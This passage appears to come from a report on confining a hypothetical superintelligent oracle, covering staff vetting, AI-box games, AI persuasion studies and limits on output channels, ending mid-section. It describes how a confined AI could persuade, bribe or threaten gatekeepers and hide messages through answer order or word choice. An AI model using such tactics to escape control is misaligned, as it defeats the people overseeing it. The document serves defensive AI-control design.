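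RAND's levels have a general weakness when used for confinement, which is that they deliberately exclude tampering with a model and misuse through legitimate access. A facility could therefore meet every requirement of the fifth level and still have a corrupt director, or gatekeepers whom the oracle had persuaded.

### How far companies have got

In 2024, RAND judged that the fifth level could not yet be reached, and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. The Security Level 5 Task Force (2026), a non-profit group, is working to make AI companies able, in the coming years, to reach that level within six months of deciding to. This suggests that none had reached it by mid-2026. The group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart et al., 2026), sorts jobs into five tiers of sensitivity, with stricter vetting for more sensitive jobs.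 It also identifies gaps that only governments may be able to fill.

Companies publish less about what they have achieved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, approval by several people and detailed logging for unreleased weights. The company says it screens and trains employees and contractors and watches for anomalous activity. These measures resemble parts of RAND's third level, but the framework gives neither a level nor the number of people with access. Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard in May 2025 but excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it had to stop. In the talk *Security*, the draft standard's lead author says that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops, a practice RAND ruled out at its second level.

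The know-how that makes AI systems better is also worth stealing, as well as the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways attackers could get it. Some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and no restriction on the machines will stop that.

A case now before a US court concerns this kind of leak. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that executives used. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, staff found the device on 30 September in a USB port behind a television. The complaint says that cameras had recorded the engineer near the room about six times that month, although the engineer was not authorized to use the room. OpenAI dismissed the engineer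 and said it had no indication that anyone had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January 2027. Prosecutors have not charged the engineer with espionage. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that a judge granted bail of $1 million in late November and said there was "no spy story" in the government's case at that point. Whatever the court decides, there was a recorder in the room and no camera, so the invented facility has to treat the room where its gatekeepers meet as carefully as the room where the oracle runs.

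### How nuclear and pathogen programmes vet people

Dividing access limits the harm one badly chosen employee can do, but someone still has to choose the employees. The longest experience with this comes from nuclear weapons. The US Department of Defense began its Personnel Reliability Program in the 1960s for people who handle or control nuclear weapons. Before someone starts, an official interviews them and reviews their background investigation, service record and medical record. From then on, they and their commanders, medical staff and colleagues must report anything that casts doubt on their reliability. Investigators traditionally repeated the background check every five years.

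The programme decertified about 5,000 people a year in the late 1970s (between 4 and 5 per cent of those enrolled) and about 2,000 in 1990 (3 per cent), according to figures that the physician Herbert Abrams collected. Common reasons included drug and alcohol abuse, psychological problems and poor performance. Few of those removed were spies or saboteurs. The programme is worthwhile, but mostly because it finds people who might make a serious mistake.

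The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program covers workers with access to nuclear weapons, their materials and certain facilities. Every year, the program repeats each worker's supervisor review, medical assessment (which includes a psychological evaluation), management evaluation and security review. Workers also take at least one unannounced drug test and one alcohol test a year. Comparable figures on removals from the program are hard to find.

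Checks on people who work with dangerous pathogens began much later, after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The FBI searches its databases for anything that legally disqualifies an applicant, such as a serious criminal record or a past committal to a mental institution. Approval lasts at most three years, and the FBI turns down well under 1 per cent of applicants. Since 2013, laboratories have also had to assess for themselves whether people are suitable to work with the most dangerous agents, such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, before granting access and for as long as it lasts.

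All three programmes screen for crime, addiction, illness, unreliability and divided loyalty. A gatekeeper at the invented facility could pass every check and still be someone who accepts the conclusion of a good argument, whatever it is, a quality that many research organisations look for when they hire.

### Where vetting has failed

The anthrax letters killed five people and infected 17 others. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, had acted alone in sending them. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors brought charges, so no court tested the case. A scientific review in 2011 found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

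Even if one doubts the conclusion, the vetting clearly failed. Ivins had a long history of serious psychological trouble and in 2000 wrote to a colleague about paranoid thoughts. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts who later read the records concluded that he should not have held a clearance and that the Army could have found the disqualifying information if it had looked. Ivins also helped the FBI examine the letters. The investigators needed an anthrax expert, and nearly everyone with the right knowledge also had the opportunity to commit the crime. An investigation at the invented facility would face the same difficulty, because the people best able to interpret the oracle's output would be the readers it might have won over.

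Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, used Ivins as one of their examples in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). In several of their cases, an organisation had a warning and did nothing useful with it. Officers had grave doubts about Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, but wrote him favourable evaluations, and he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Writing a favourable evaluation avoids the effort of defending a bad one and helps to move a difficult colleague to another unit.

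Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her in 1984. Officials had taken Sikh guards off close protection after the army attacked the Golden Temple, the holiest Sikh shrine, but Gandhi wanted them back. The two killers then arranged to be on duty at the same time. Bunn and Sagan conclude that organisations should not assume insiders will act alone. The killers were also responding to the same grievance, which resembles two gatekeepers responding to the same argument from an oracle. Pairing people protects against this only if they would respond differently to that argument.

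Vetting individuals can also miss a habit that a whole group shares. In 2014 the US Air Force found that nearly 100 officers at one nuclear missile base had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. All of them had passed the Personnel Reliability Program.

### The arithmetic of screening

Even a very good test produces mostly false alarms when the people it looks for are rare. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the facility and 2 of them are dangerous. The screen catches 80 per cent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. The average results would be:

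| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Harmless | 49.9 | 948.1 | 998 |
| Total | 51.5 | 948.5 | 1,000 |

About 3 per cent of the people flagged (1.6 of 51.5) are dangerous, so a manager who treats a flag as proof will be wrong about 97 times in 100.

The screen is still useful for hiring because the facility needs only 20 people and can reject everyone flagged. If it picked 20 applicants at random, there would be about a 4 per cent chance that at least one was dangerous. Picking them from the cleared group brings this below 1 per cent. About 50 harmless people lose the chance of a job, which is unfair to them but a small harm compared with the risk. The facility should keep its reason for rejecting them confidential, because a rumour that someone failed a security screen for a superintelligence project could harm that person for years.

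Real screens are probably much worse than this one. In 2003 the US National Research Council worked through a similar example for the polygraph, with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. A polygraph set to catch 8 of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. One set strictly enough to flag only about 40 innocent people would catch 2 spies and miss the other 8. Nobody can measure how well a screen detects gatekeepers who would release a superintelligence, because no gatekeeper has ever released one.

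Screening also assesses people only before they are hired. An employee may later run into debt, or a foreign government may threaten the employee's family. Above all, the oracle itself may change the employee's mind, which no check before the job can detect. For the invented facility, this is the strongest reason to keep watching people after hiring them.

### Watching staff without silencing them

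Monitoring also produces false alarms, with worse consequences for the people flagged. If the facility checked all 20 staff every month with a test that wrongly flagged 5 per cent, it would get about one false alarm a month. Over a year, a harmless person would have a 46 per cent chance of being flagged at least once, so an organisation that suspended people on that basis could not keep its staff.

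The response to a first alarm therefore has to be mild and easy to reverse. A gatekeeper who starts coming in at night to reread old answers might move to other work for a week, on full pay, while a supervisor reviews the log and talks to them. The Human Reliability Program treats temporary removal as a precaution, not a finding against the person. Staff have less reason to hide problems if they see colleagues return from temporary removal without harm to their careers.

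The main danger of strict monitoring is that people will hide their problems. In 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner, used a cockpit lock designed to stop hijackers to keep the captain out, then flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Doctors had judged Lubitz unfit to work, but he kept this from the airline. French investigators thought that fear of losing his right to fly, and his income, had contributed to his concealment.

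People who question or guard a superintelligence will have the same fear. A reader who has begun to lie awake over one of the oracle's arguments most needs to speak up, but if a rule ends the career of anyone who does, the other readers will learn to keep quiet. The facility can reduce this fear by letting staff talk to a doctor who reports only whether they are fit for duty, guaranteeing their pay during leave, and hiring enough people that one absence does not stop the project. Some staff will still hide their trouble, but the facility will learn of more problems this way than by threatening people, since monitoring picks up what people do but often misses what they have come to believe.

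Monitoring also produces files on each person's debts, illnesses, family and doubts. Babcock and colleagues class some information as sensitive because an AI could use it for social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. A gatekeeper's vetting file would be very useful for this. The facility has to keep these files off every machine connected to the oracle and away from the questioners, who might otherwise accidentally include a detail in a question.

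People with access will also leave their jobs. In September 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA expanded its guide on insider threats, and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) describes its steps for dismissals. Managers should coordinate with security staff, cut off physical and remote access according to the risk, recover equipment, and let nobody back in without an escort. The guide also warns that insiders with privileged access could alter a model's parameters. The dismissal steps work for badges and laptops but cannot erase what a reader remembers, and a former reader who believes the oracle deserves its freedom may later persuade a newspaper or a legislator.

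### The model as an insider

Security specialists have begun to apply the same methods to AI systems themselves. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that organisations should treat every advanced model as an insider risk. He uses "Super Intelligence" to mean the systems that companies already use. A model can be a risk without being malicious, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control.

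Nadella would keep the controls over what a model can do outside the model, where it cannot tamper with them. Every meaningful action should leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read, and no model should check its own work or control the evidence about its behaviour. An authorised person should always be able to stop the model. His company, Microsoft, sells access-management software and would profit if businesses took this advice, but the advice is sound and mostly decades old.

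A model differs from a human insider in some ways that matter for confinement. Much of human security relies on deterrence, such as the threat of prison for stealing a file. A model has no career or family to lose, and no past for an investigator to check. Copies of a model also share its faults, so if one copy would betray its owners in some situation, the others probably would too. The 2 dangerous applicants in the screening example, by contrast, were separate people who would probably never meet. However, developers can put a model through the same test thousands of times with small changes, which nobody can do to a person, though the results are less informative if the model recognises the tests.

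At the invented facility, least privilege for the oracle means it has no accounts, cannot see the logs, and is not told who will read its answers. Least privilege is harder to apply to the ordinary AI tools that staff use. Suppose the three readers fall behind and ask for a weaker AI to summarise the oracle's output. That assistant would in effect be a fourth reader, because it would read everything the oracle wrote and its summaries would determine what people saw. It might also follow instructions hidden in the text. The facility would have to add the assistant to the table of powers, apply the human readers' restrictions to it, and have a person compare its summaries with the originals.

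## How far an AI could persuade its gatekeepers

The three readers at the invented facility will see every word the oracle writes. If each of the 200 answers runs to 500 words, they will read about 100,000 words in six months, roughly the length of a novel. The facility has to decide how persuasive to assume the oracle's writing could be. If it assumes too little, the oracle may win someone over before anyone notices, but assuming too much will lead it to restrict contact so tightly that the answers are of little use.

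### The AI-box experiments

The best-known evidence comes from a game that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2002 to people who felt sure that no AI could talk them into releasing it. He played the AI and the other person played the gatekeeper in a private text chat that lasted at least two hours. Yudkowsky offered to pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for holding out, but both gatekeepers released him.

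Yudkowsky then wrote a protocol for later players. The AI player may lie and use any argument, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but can ignore the arguments, drop out of character or keep refusing. A release counts only if the gatekeeper means it. Neither player may reveal the conversation afterwards unless both agree.

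Some of these rules make the AI's task harder than it would be in reality. A real oracle could succeed by tricking someone or by getting them to accept a dangerous blueprint, but neither counts as a win in the game. Other rules make the task easier by giving the AI advantages that a well-run facility would not allow. The gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI and cannot consult colleagues. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the players skip ahead a week and continue. If the gatekeeper tests the AI, the AI player decides what the test shows.

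Yudkowsky played three more games after people offered stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one, lost the next two and stopped. That makes three releases in five games. Yudkowsky chose the gatekeepers, and his stated policy was to accept only people who advocated boxing and could not imagine how an AI would persuade them, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true release rate could lie anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent.

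Gatekeepers seem to have won most of the games other people played. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once as the AI in 2013, after an earlier loss. Tuxedage then lost two more games. Tuxedage called victories for the AI a "statistical anomaly". The gatekeeper who lost to Tuxedage later stopped endorsing the decision, but said they had stayed persuaded for "quite a while", and a real gatekeeper would need only a few minutes to approve a release.

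*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a more recent game, in which the gatekeeper, datawitch, played against a housemate with no money at stake. Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose, but gave in after about four hours. Some readers then offered to bet $10,000 or more that they would hold out, and others mentioned games they had won as gatekeeper and never written up. Dull victories like these probably go unreported more often than surprising defeats. One exception is *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, which describes a game that the gatekeeper won and found uninteresting.

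The players rarely publish transcripts, so nobody else can tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to an argument, to tiredness, or to a wish to make people take AI safety seriously. A human played the superintelligence, so the games cannot measure what a superintelligence could do. Every gatekeeper also knew that typing the words would release nothing. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

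They do refute the common argument that a gatekeeper who cannot think of anything that would persuade them will not be persuaded. Several of these gatekeepers were confident for that reason, and they lost to an opponent of ordinary human intelligence. A gatekeeper's own confidence is therefore very weak evidence in a safety case.

### AI against human persuaders

Controlled studies have involved far more people, though the stakes were lower still. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with the chatbot GPT-4. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect persisted two months later. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64 per cent of the time, excluding ties, when it had a few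 personal details about its opponent, such as age and politics, but it had no clear advantage without those details.

The humans in these debates had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to persuade. Most of the 1,242 participants took a ten-question quiz with money for correct answers. Either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer many of them towards an answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5 per cent of the time and the paid humans 59.9 per cent. When the advice was wrong, they followed Claude 45.7 per cent of the time and the humans 35.4 per cent. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did about as well as the humans overall but was better at misleading people.

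In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied why some models persuade better than others. They had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51 per cent, and telling it to rely on facts and evidence increased it by 27 per cent. Both also made its claims less accurate. Giving the model personal details about the listener added less than half a point on a 100-point scale, but those details came from only a few survey answers, far less than a gatekeeper's vetting file contains.

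At the end of 2025 it was still unclear whether AI was more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the few existing comparisons and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with 30- to 60-second campaign videos in an experiment and found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive.

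*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of six AI models with that of increasingly skilled humans. Listeners rated a British policy proposal out of 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

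| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with a chat on a neutral subject |
|---|---|
| 132 crowd workers chosen at random | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to the debaters' speed and message length | About 9.7 points |
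| AI without limits | About 13 points |

Coaching that let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place did not significantly improve their results. Slowing the AI down eliminated its advantage over the debaters. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation with no limit and about 12 under the debaters' limits. Listeners were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were making false claims.

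So limiting the length of answers would probably remove most of the advantage that these models had over experts, but the gatekeepers would still face something as persuasive as a champion debater. A superintelligence might also need fewer words to be just as persuasive, and no experiment on current models can rule that out.

### From opinions to actions

A gatekeeper has to act to let an oracle out, and people often change their opinions without acting on them. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also measured donations. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

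*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for petitions in two experiments with 14,779 people. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed a real petition under their own names by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had disagreed, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

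If the same holds for gatekeepers, an oracle would find it easier to get a sympathetic gatekeeper to act than to convert a hostile one. A gatekeeper who privately doubts the confinement would then be a greater risk than any measure of how easily they change their mind would suggest. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis of people signing petitions, so it is only a reason to watch for sympathy among gatekeepers.

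Developers have begun to run such tests on their own models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports one by Google DeepMind, which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a policy, an investment or a health supplement with the model or read information cards that favoured one side. The researchers told the model to manipulate some participants, and with others gave it only a hidden goal. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained manipulative elements, such as appeals to fear or guilt, when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8 per cent when it had only the goal.

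The model with only a hidden goal and the openly manipulative version both moved opinions on policy more than the cards did, but the openly manipulative version did not do significantly better than the other. On health, the model with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries. So a supervisor who searched the oracle's answers for manipulative phrases would learn little about whether it was persuading anyone. Good results in one setting would also not show that staff were safe in another.

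### Whether the results apply to gatekeepers

There are good reasons to doubt that these results apply to gatekeepers. Most people in the studies had no orders to follow and nothing to lose by changing their minds. Listeners in the expert contest were not told whether they were talking to a machine, whereas a gatekeeper knows the oracle is an AI and has a duty to distrust it. The effects were also modest. A gatekeeper whose support for release rose 13 points, from 5 to 18 out of 100, would still firmly oppose it.

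Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their listeners five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about a point of that lead with each question. People who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one were less likely to follow Claude afterwards.

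Greater scale also does not seem to bring overwhelming persuasive power. In the 2025 study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasiveness. If that trend continued, a model trained with a million times as much would gain less than 10 points. One reader of datawitch's account objected more simply that prisoners talk to their guards every day and hardly ever escape.

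A confined AI might persuade its readers more than the AI in the contest with experts did, because they would have more contact with it. In the contest, the AI wrote about 1,800 words in a typical conversation. The readers at the facility would see more than 50 times as much, and any effect that faded overnight could return with the next morning's answer. Fading also helps only if a release takes months to arrange. In addition, some people are persuaded more than the average suggests. Among listeners who began the contest opposed to a policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it.

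The quiz takers' growing distrust is not very reassuring either, because they were reacting to repeated bad advice from Claude that they could recognise. A hostile oracle could answer 199 questions correctly and mislead its keepers only on the last, after six months of evidence that it was reliable. The trend in persuasiveness with computing power comes from single short conversations about politics with models far below superintelligence, so it is weak evidence of how persuasive a superintelligence would be with months to work on one person.

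A few prisoners persuade staff to help them escape, even though prisoners are no cleverer than the people guarding them. In 2015 two murderers escaped from the Clinton prison in New York with tools that Joyce Mitchell, a civilian supervisor in the prison's tailor shop, had smuggled in for them. She had worked alongside them for months and grown close to them. A guard who passed on one of the deliveries said he had not known what was in it.

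How AI ranks against human persuaders is more useful to the facility than percentage points from a survey, which cannot show how likely its gatekeepers are to give way. AI already matches or beats the best human persuaders that researchers have tested in text, and human persuaders sometimes get trusted staff to break serious rules. It would be reckless to assume that a superintelligence would be less persuasive than humans.

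### When the argument is a good one

An oracle's argument for release might also be correct. The oracle might be able to cure the disease it describes, and delaying its release might really be killing people.

Whether a good argument should change the gatekeepers' minds depends on how easily a dangerous oracle could have produced it. Suppose they think there is a one in five chance that the oracle is safe to release, and it then gives them an argument they cannot fault. If a safe oracle would produce such an argument nine times in ten and a dangerous one only once in ten, the chance that it is safe rises to 69 per cent. If a dangerous one would also produce it nine times in ten, the chance stays at one in five, even though the argument may feel just as convincing.

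Gatekeepers can still learn from the oracle if they check its claims by means it does not control. Laboratory tests can show whether a drug works, for example, but not whether the oracle has good intentions.

### Four ways to move a gatekeeper

An AI could get a gatekeeper to break the rules by giving them a false belief, convincing them that doing so is morally right, offering a reward or making a threat. Each method leaves the gatekeeper in a different state of mind, so colleagues would have to look for different signs.

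A gatekeeper may release a file because they wrongly believe that it is harmless or that someone has already authorised this. They think they are doing their job and have no reason to hide it, so a colleague who checks the facts can often stop them. Most of the controlled evidence is about persuading people of something false, including the quiz experiment in which Claude led people to wrong answers.

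Someone who accepts a bribe knows that they are breaking the rules and hides it. The AI-box protocol bans real rewards, so its games provide no evidence about how well bribes would work. Organisations have long experience of bribery between people, which matters most for the supervisors. Unlike an ordinary briber, an oracle may have only answers to offer, although some people could value an answer more than money.

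A confined AI would find it harder to make a threat credible. It cannot hurt anyone unless it gets out or finds someone outside to act for it, so the gatekeeper has to believe that one of these will happen even without the gatekeeper's help. Reporting the threat at once removes much of its force. Researchers cannot test serious threats on volunteers, and Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low in their experiments because causing real harm would be unethical.

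Moral conviction is the hardest of the four to guard against. The gatekeeper believes releasing the AI is right, perhaps because it would save lives or because confinement is cruel. They may be willing to lose their career, so the threat of punishment will not necessarily stop them. They may also tell the truth about everything except what they plan to do.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The clearest example of an employee taking up a system's cause comes from Google. In autumn 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the company's Responsible AI organisation, began testing an unreleased chatbot called LaMDA for discriminatory and hateful language. He came to believe that it was a person with feelings and wishes. In April 2022 he presented his case to executives, who looked into it and disagreed. Lemoine invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a congressional committee aide. Google put him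 on paid leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules, and the *Washington Post* published his story a few days later. Google dismissed him in July.

Lemoine gained nothing from this and lost his job. He seems to have acted in good faith, and nothing suggests that he tried to copy or release LaMDA. Like a reader at the invented facility, he had the job of examining the system's output for problems. He told the *Post* that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, and colleagues would find it hard to change such a conclusion with technical facts.

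LaMDA was far weaker than the chatbots people use today, and there is no sign that it was trying to recruit anyone. But only one employee responded this way. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. A rate of one in several hundred would be tolerable among 20 staff if the oracle were as passive as LaMDA, but the facility has no reason to expect that of a superintelligence.

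Lemoine also argued his case openly, which gave Google time to respond. Ana Montes, by contrast, spied for Cuba for about 16 years while working as an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency. She did it because she thought American policy in Latin America was unjust. She took almost no money and passed a polygraph test during that time. A gatekeeper who shared Lemoine's convictions but acted as secretly as Montes would be very hard to detect.

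### Attachment to chatbots

Since LaMDA, attachment to chatbots has become common enough for companies to measure. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that was over a million people. At the same rate, probably nobody on a staff of 20 would be affected.

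Unlike typical users, though, the staff would work with the oracle full-time. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week trial with 981 people. Those who used a chatbot most each day also reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. It is unclear whether heavy use caused the loneliness, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

Users who are attached to a system can influence what happens to it even if they have no authority over it. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. A facility that decided to switch off a popular oracle might face similar pressure from people who had only read its published answers.

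### How much persuasive power to assume

The facility should assume that the oracle can eventually persuade any one person who reads its raw output for months. This may be too pessimistic, but no available evidence could show that it is. The assumption applies mainly to the three readers, because the gatekeepers see only edited answers. However, a reader whom the oracle had convinced could repeat its arguments to the gatekeepers. The facility therefore has to arrange its decisions so that persuading one person is not enough.

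In 2025 Dassanayake and colleagues proposed that developers' safety cases should address the risk of a model manipulating the company's own staff. The invented facility's safety case already includes a claim that the oracle cannot persuade enough gatekeepers to release it, with experiments using weaker persuaders as evidence. These experiments would at least resemble gatekeeping more closely than a survey about British politics does. In one such experiment, a current AI could spend several weeks trying to get each gatekeeper to break a genuine but harmless rule. The gatekeepers would have given general consent but would not know when the attempts would come.

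The claim would be in serious doubt if any gatekeeper gave way, but the result would prove little even if they all held out. Suppose each of the 5 gatekeepers resisted 20 separate attempts. Having no failures in 100 trials is statistically consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent per attempt. If the oracle made one attempt with each of its 200 answers, a 3 per cent rate would make at least one failure almost certain, even if the oracle were no more persuasive than the AI in the trials.

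## Designing decisions so that persuading one person is not enough

The hypothetical facility must expect the oracle to persuade someone over the course of its 200 answers. It can limit the damage by restricting what the oracle can use to persuade people, and by requiring several people to agree before anything leaves the facility. Both measures depend on gatekeepers still reading what they approve after months of almost entirely harmless requests.

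### Limiting what reaches people

*The AGI Containment Problem* advises developers to become stricter as their AI becomes more intelligent. Past some level of intelligence, an untrusted AI should not have two-way conversations with anyone. At a still higher level, staff should take great care even with its log files and performance figures.

The slides that accompany *The AGI Containment Problem* also advise on who may see which output. Output is safer if the AI controls it less directly, so a record of how long a calculation took is safer than a paragraph the AI composed. It is also safer if the AI produced it for a known purpose other than persuasion, such as winning at chess. Publishing an output is much riskier than showing it to a few developers. At the facility, a table of quantities and temperatures for making the vaccine could therefore go to more people than the paragraph explaining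 it. Nobody should receive pictures without checks, because they could hide messages or exploit a flaw in the software that displays them.

The strictest policy is to ask only a few multiple-choice questions. Babcock and colleagues credit the idea to Yampolskiy, who claimed only that a more secure protocol might delay the harm. In one version the oracle answers yes or no, and a secure program shuffles the answers before anyone sees them. Otherwise, the oracle could send a message through the order of its answers. The order of 20 answers can carry 61 bits, three times as much as the answers themselves.

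| Channel | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| 20 yes/no answers in shuffled order | 20 bits |
| 20 yes/no answers in an order the oracle chooses | 81 bits |
| 500 words of ordinary English, about 3,000 characters | About 3,000 bits |
| 3,000 characters in any combination of 26 letters and a space | About 14,000 bits |

The last figure is 3,000 characters multiplied by the 4.75 bits that one symbol out of 27 can carry. It is higher than the figure for ordinary English because English is predictable. A reader would notice a page of random letters, but a careful writer could still use some of the extra capacity, for instance by choosing between synonyms according to a code.

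An oracle limited to twenty bits can give 1,048,576 replies, and the keepers have in effect written all of them by writing the questions. The oracle can choose among these replies but cannot add a sentence of its own, so it cannot make an argument. If it could write 3,000 characters instead, the number of possible texts would have more than 4,000 digits, and nobody could check in advance how all of them would affect a reader.

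A 20-bit channel can still be useful if people can list the possible answers themselves. Chemists could number about a million variants of a vaccine recipe in binary and ask the oracle for each of the 20 digits of the best one's number. But they could not ask for a recipe that nobody had thought of, which is the main reason to consult a superintelligence. They would also get no explanation, so they would have to test the chosen recipe as thoroughly as one picked at random. *The AGI Containment Problem* acknowledges that this policy would severely reduce an AI's usefulness and make it much harder to study.

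Short answers can also do harm if people act on them. If one recipe in the million made a slow poison, a hostile oracle would need only 20 bits to select it. The chemists therefore have to check beforehand that every recipe on the list is safe enough to test. This is a lot of work, but they can do it all without reading anything the oracle has written.

The facility could sort its 200 questions by whether experts can write out the possible answers. If they can, the oracle would only choose among those answers. It would write text only for the remaining questions, and the facility would need a specific reason to allow this for each one.

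### Fixed questions, rotation and delay

In a conversation, the oracle can learn from each question and use its answer to influence the next one. Fixing the questions in advance prevents this. The facility could submit them in batches of 20 and erase whatever the oracle had stored about one question before asking another. A similar measure is to prevent an AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Babcock and colleagues list it among the measures that responsible developers might accept even under competition. The questioners would be unable to ask immediate follow-ups, which are often how people find out that an answer is wrong.

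Rotating the readers limits how long the oracle has to work on each of them. If it wins people over slowly, as the Clinton prisoners did, replacing the readers every two months would cut most attempts short. If it can persuade someone within hours, as in some of the AI-box games, rotation would only give it more people to try. Three sets of readers would expose nine people to the raw output instead of three. Rotation is therefore worth having only if former readers have no further say in what leaves the facility.

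A waiting period gives persuasion time to fade. For a request to widen the oracle's access, the gatekeepers could vote, spend a month reading nothing from the oracle, and vote again. The request would need to pass both votes. A month would be too long to hold every answer about vaccines, so ordinary answers might wait two days. The oracle can argue against any delay by pointing out that people are dying in the meantime, so the facility should fix the waiting times before the oracle can make this argument, and nobody on the staff should be able to shorten them.

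The gatekeepers who approve an answer should also stay away from the readers, who might pass on the oracle's arguments in conversation. At the facility, gatekeepers would receive the question, the edited answer and the results of any outside tests, but neither the oracle's reasons nor the reader's opinion. The drawback is that readers know the material best and may notice a flaw that gatekeepers would miss. A sensible compromise would let readers send the gatekeepers a warning but never a recommendation.

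### How many gatekeepers must agree

Under k-of-n approval, an action needs the consent of at least k out of n authorised people. The simplest case is the two-person rule, which militaries use when they handle nuclear weapons. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) reports that the forces that guard Russia's nuclear weapons require three people.

Suppose, for illustration, that the oracle has an independent 5 per cent chance of persuading each of the 5 gatekeepers during the project. If any one of them can release it, the chance of a release is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if there were only one gatekeeper.

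If the rule requires three of the five, we have to add the chances that the oracle wins over exactly three, exactly four or all five. There are 10 ways to choose three people out of five and 5 ways to choose four, which gives:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

So the chance of a release falls from 23 per cent to about 0.12 per cent, or roughly 1 in 860. This requires no extra staff, and hardly any other change to the facility's rules would achieve as much.

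The calculation also depends on each gatekeeper being more likely to resist than to give way. If the oracle had a 60 per cent chance of persuading each of them, it would have a 68 per cent chance of persuading at least three of the five, and a vote would be worse than leaving the decision to one person. A k-of-n rule therefore can't replace limits on what the gatekeepers read, since those limits keep the chance of persuading each person low.

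### When one argument persuades everyone

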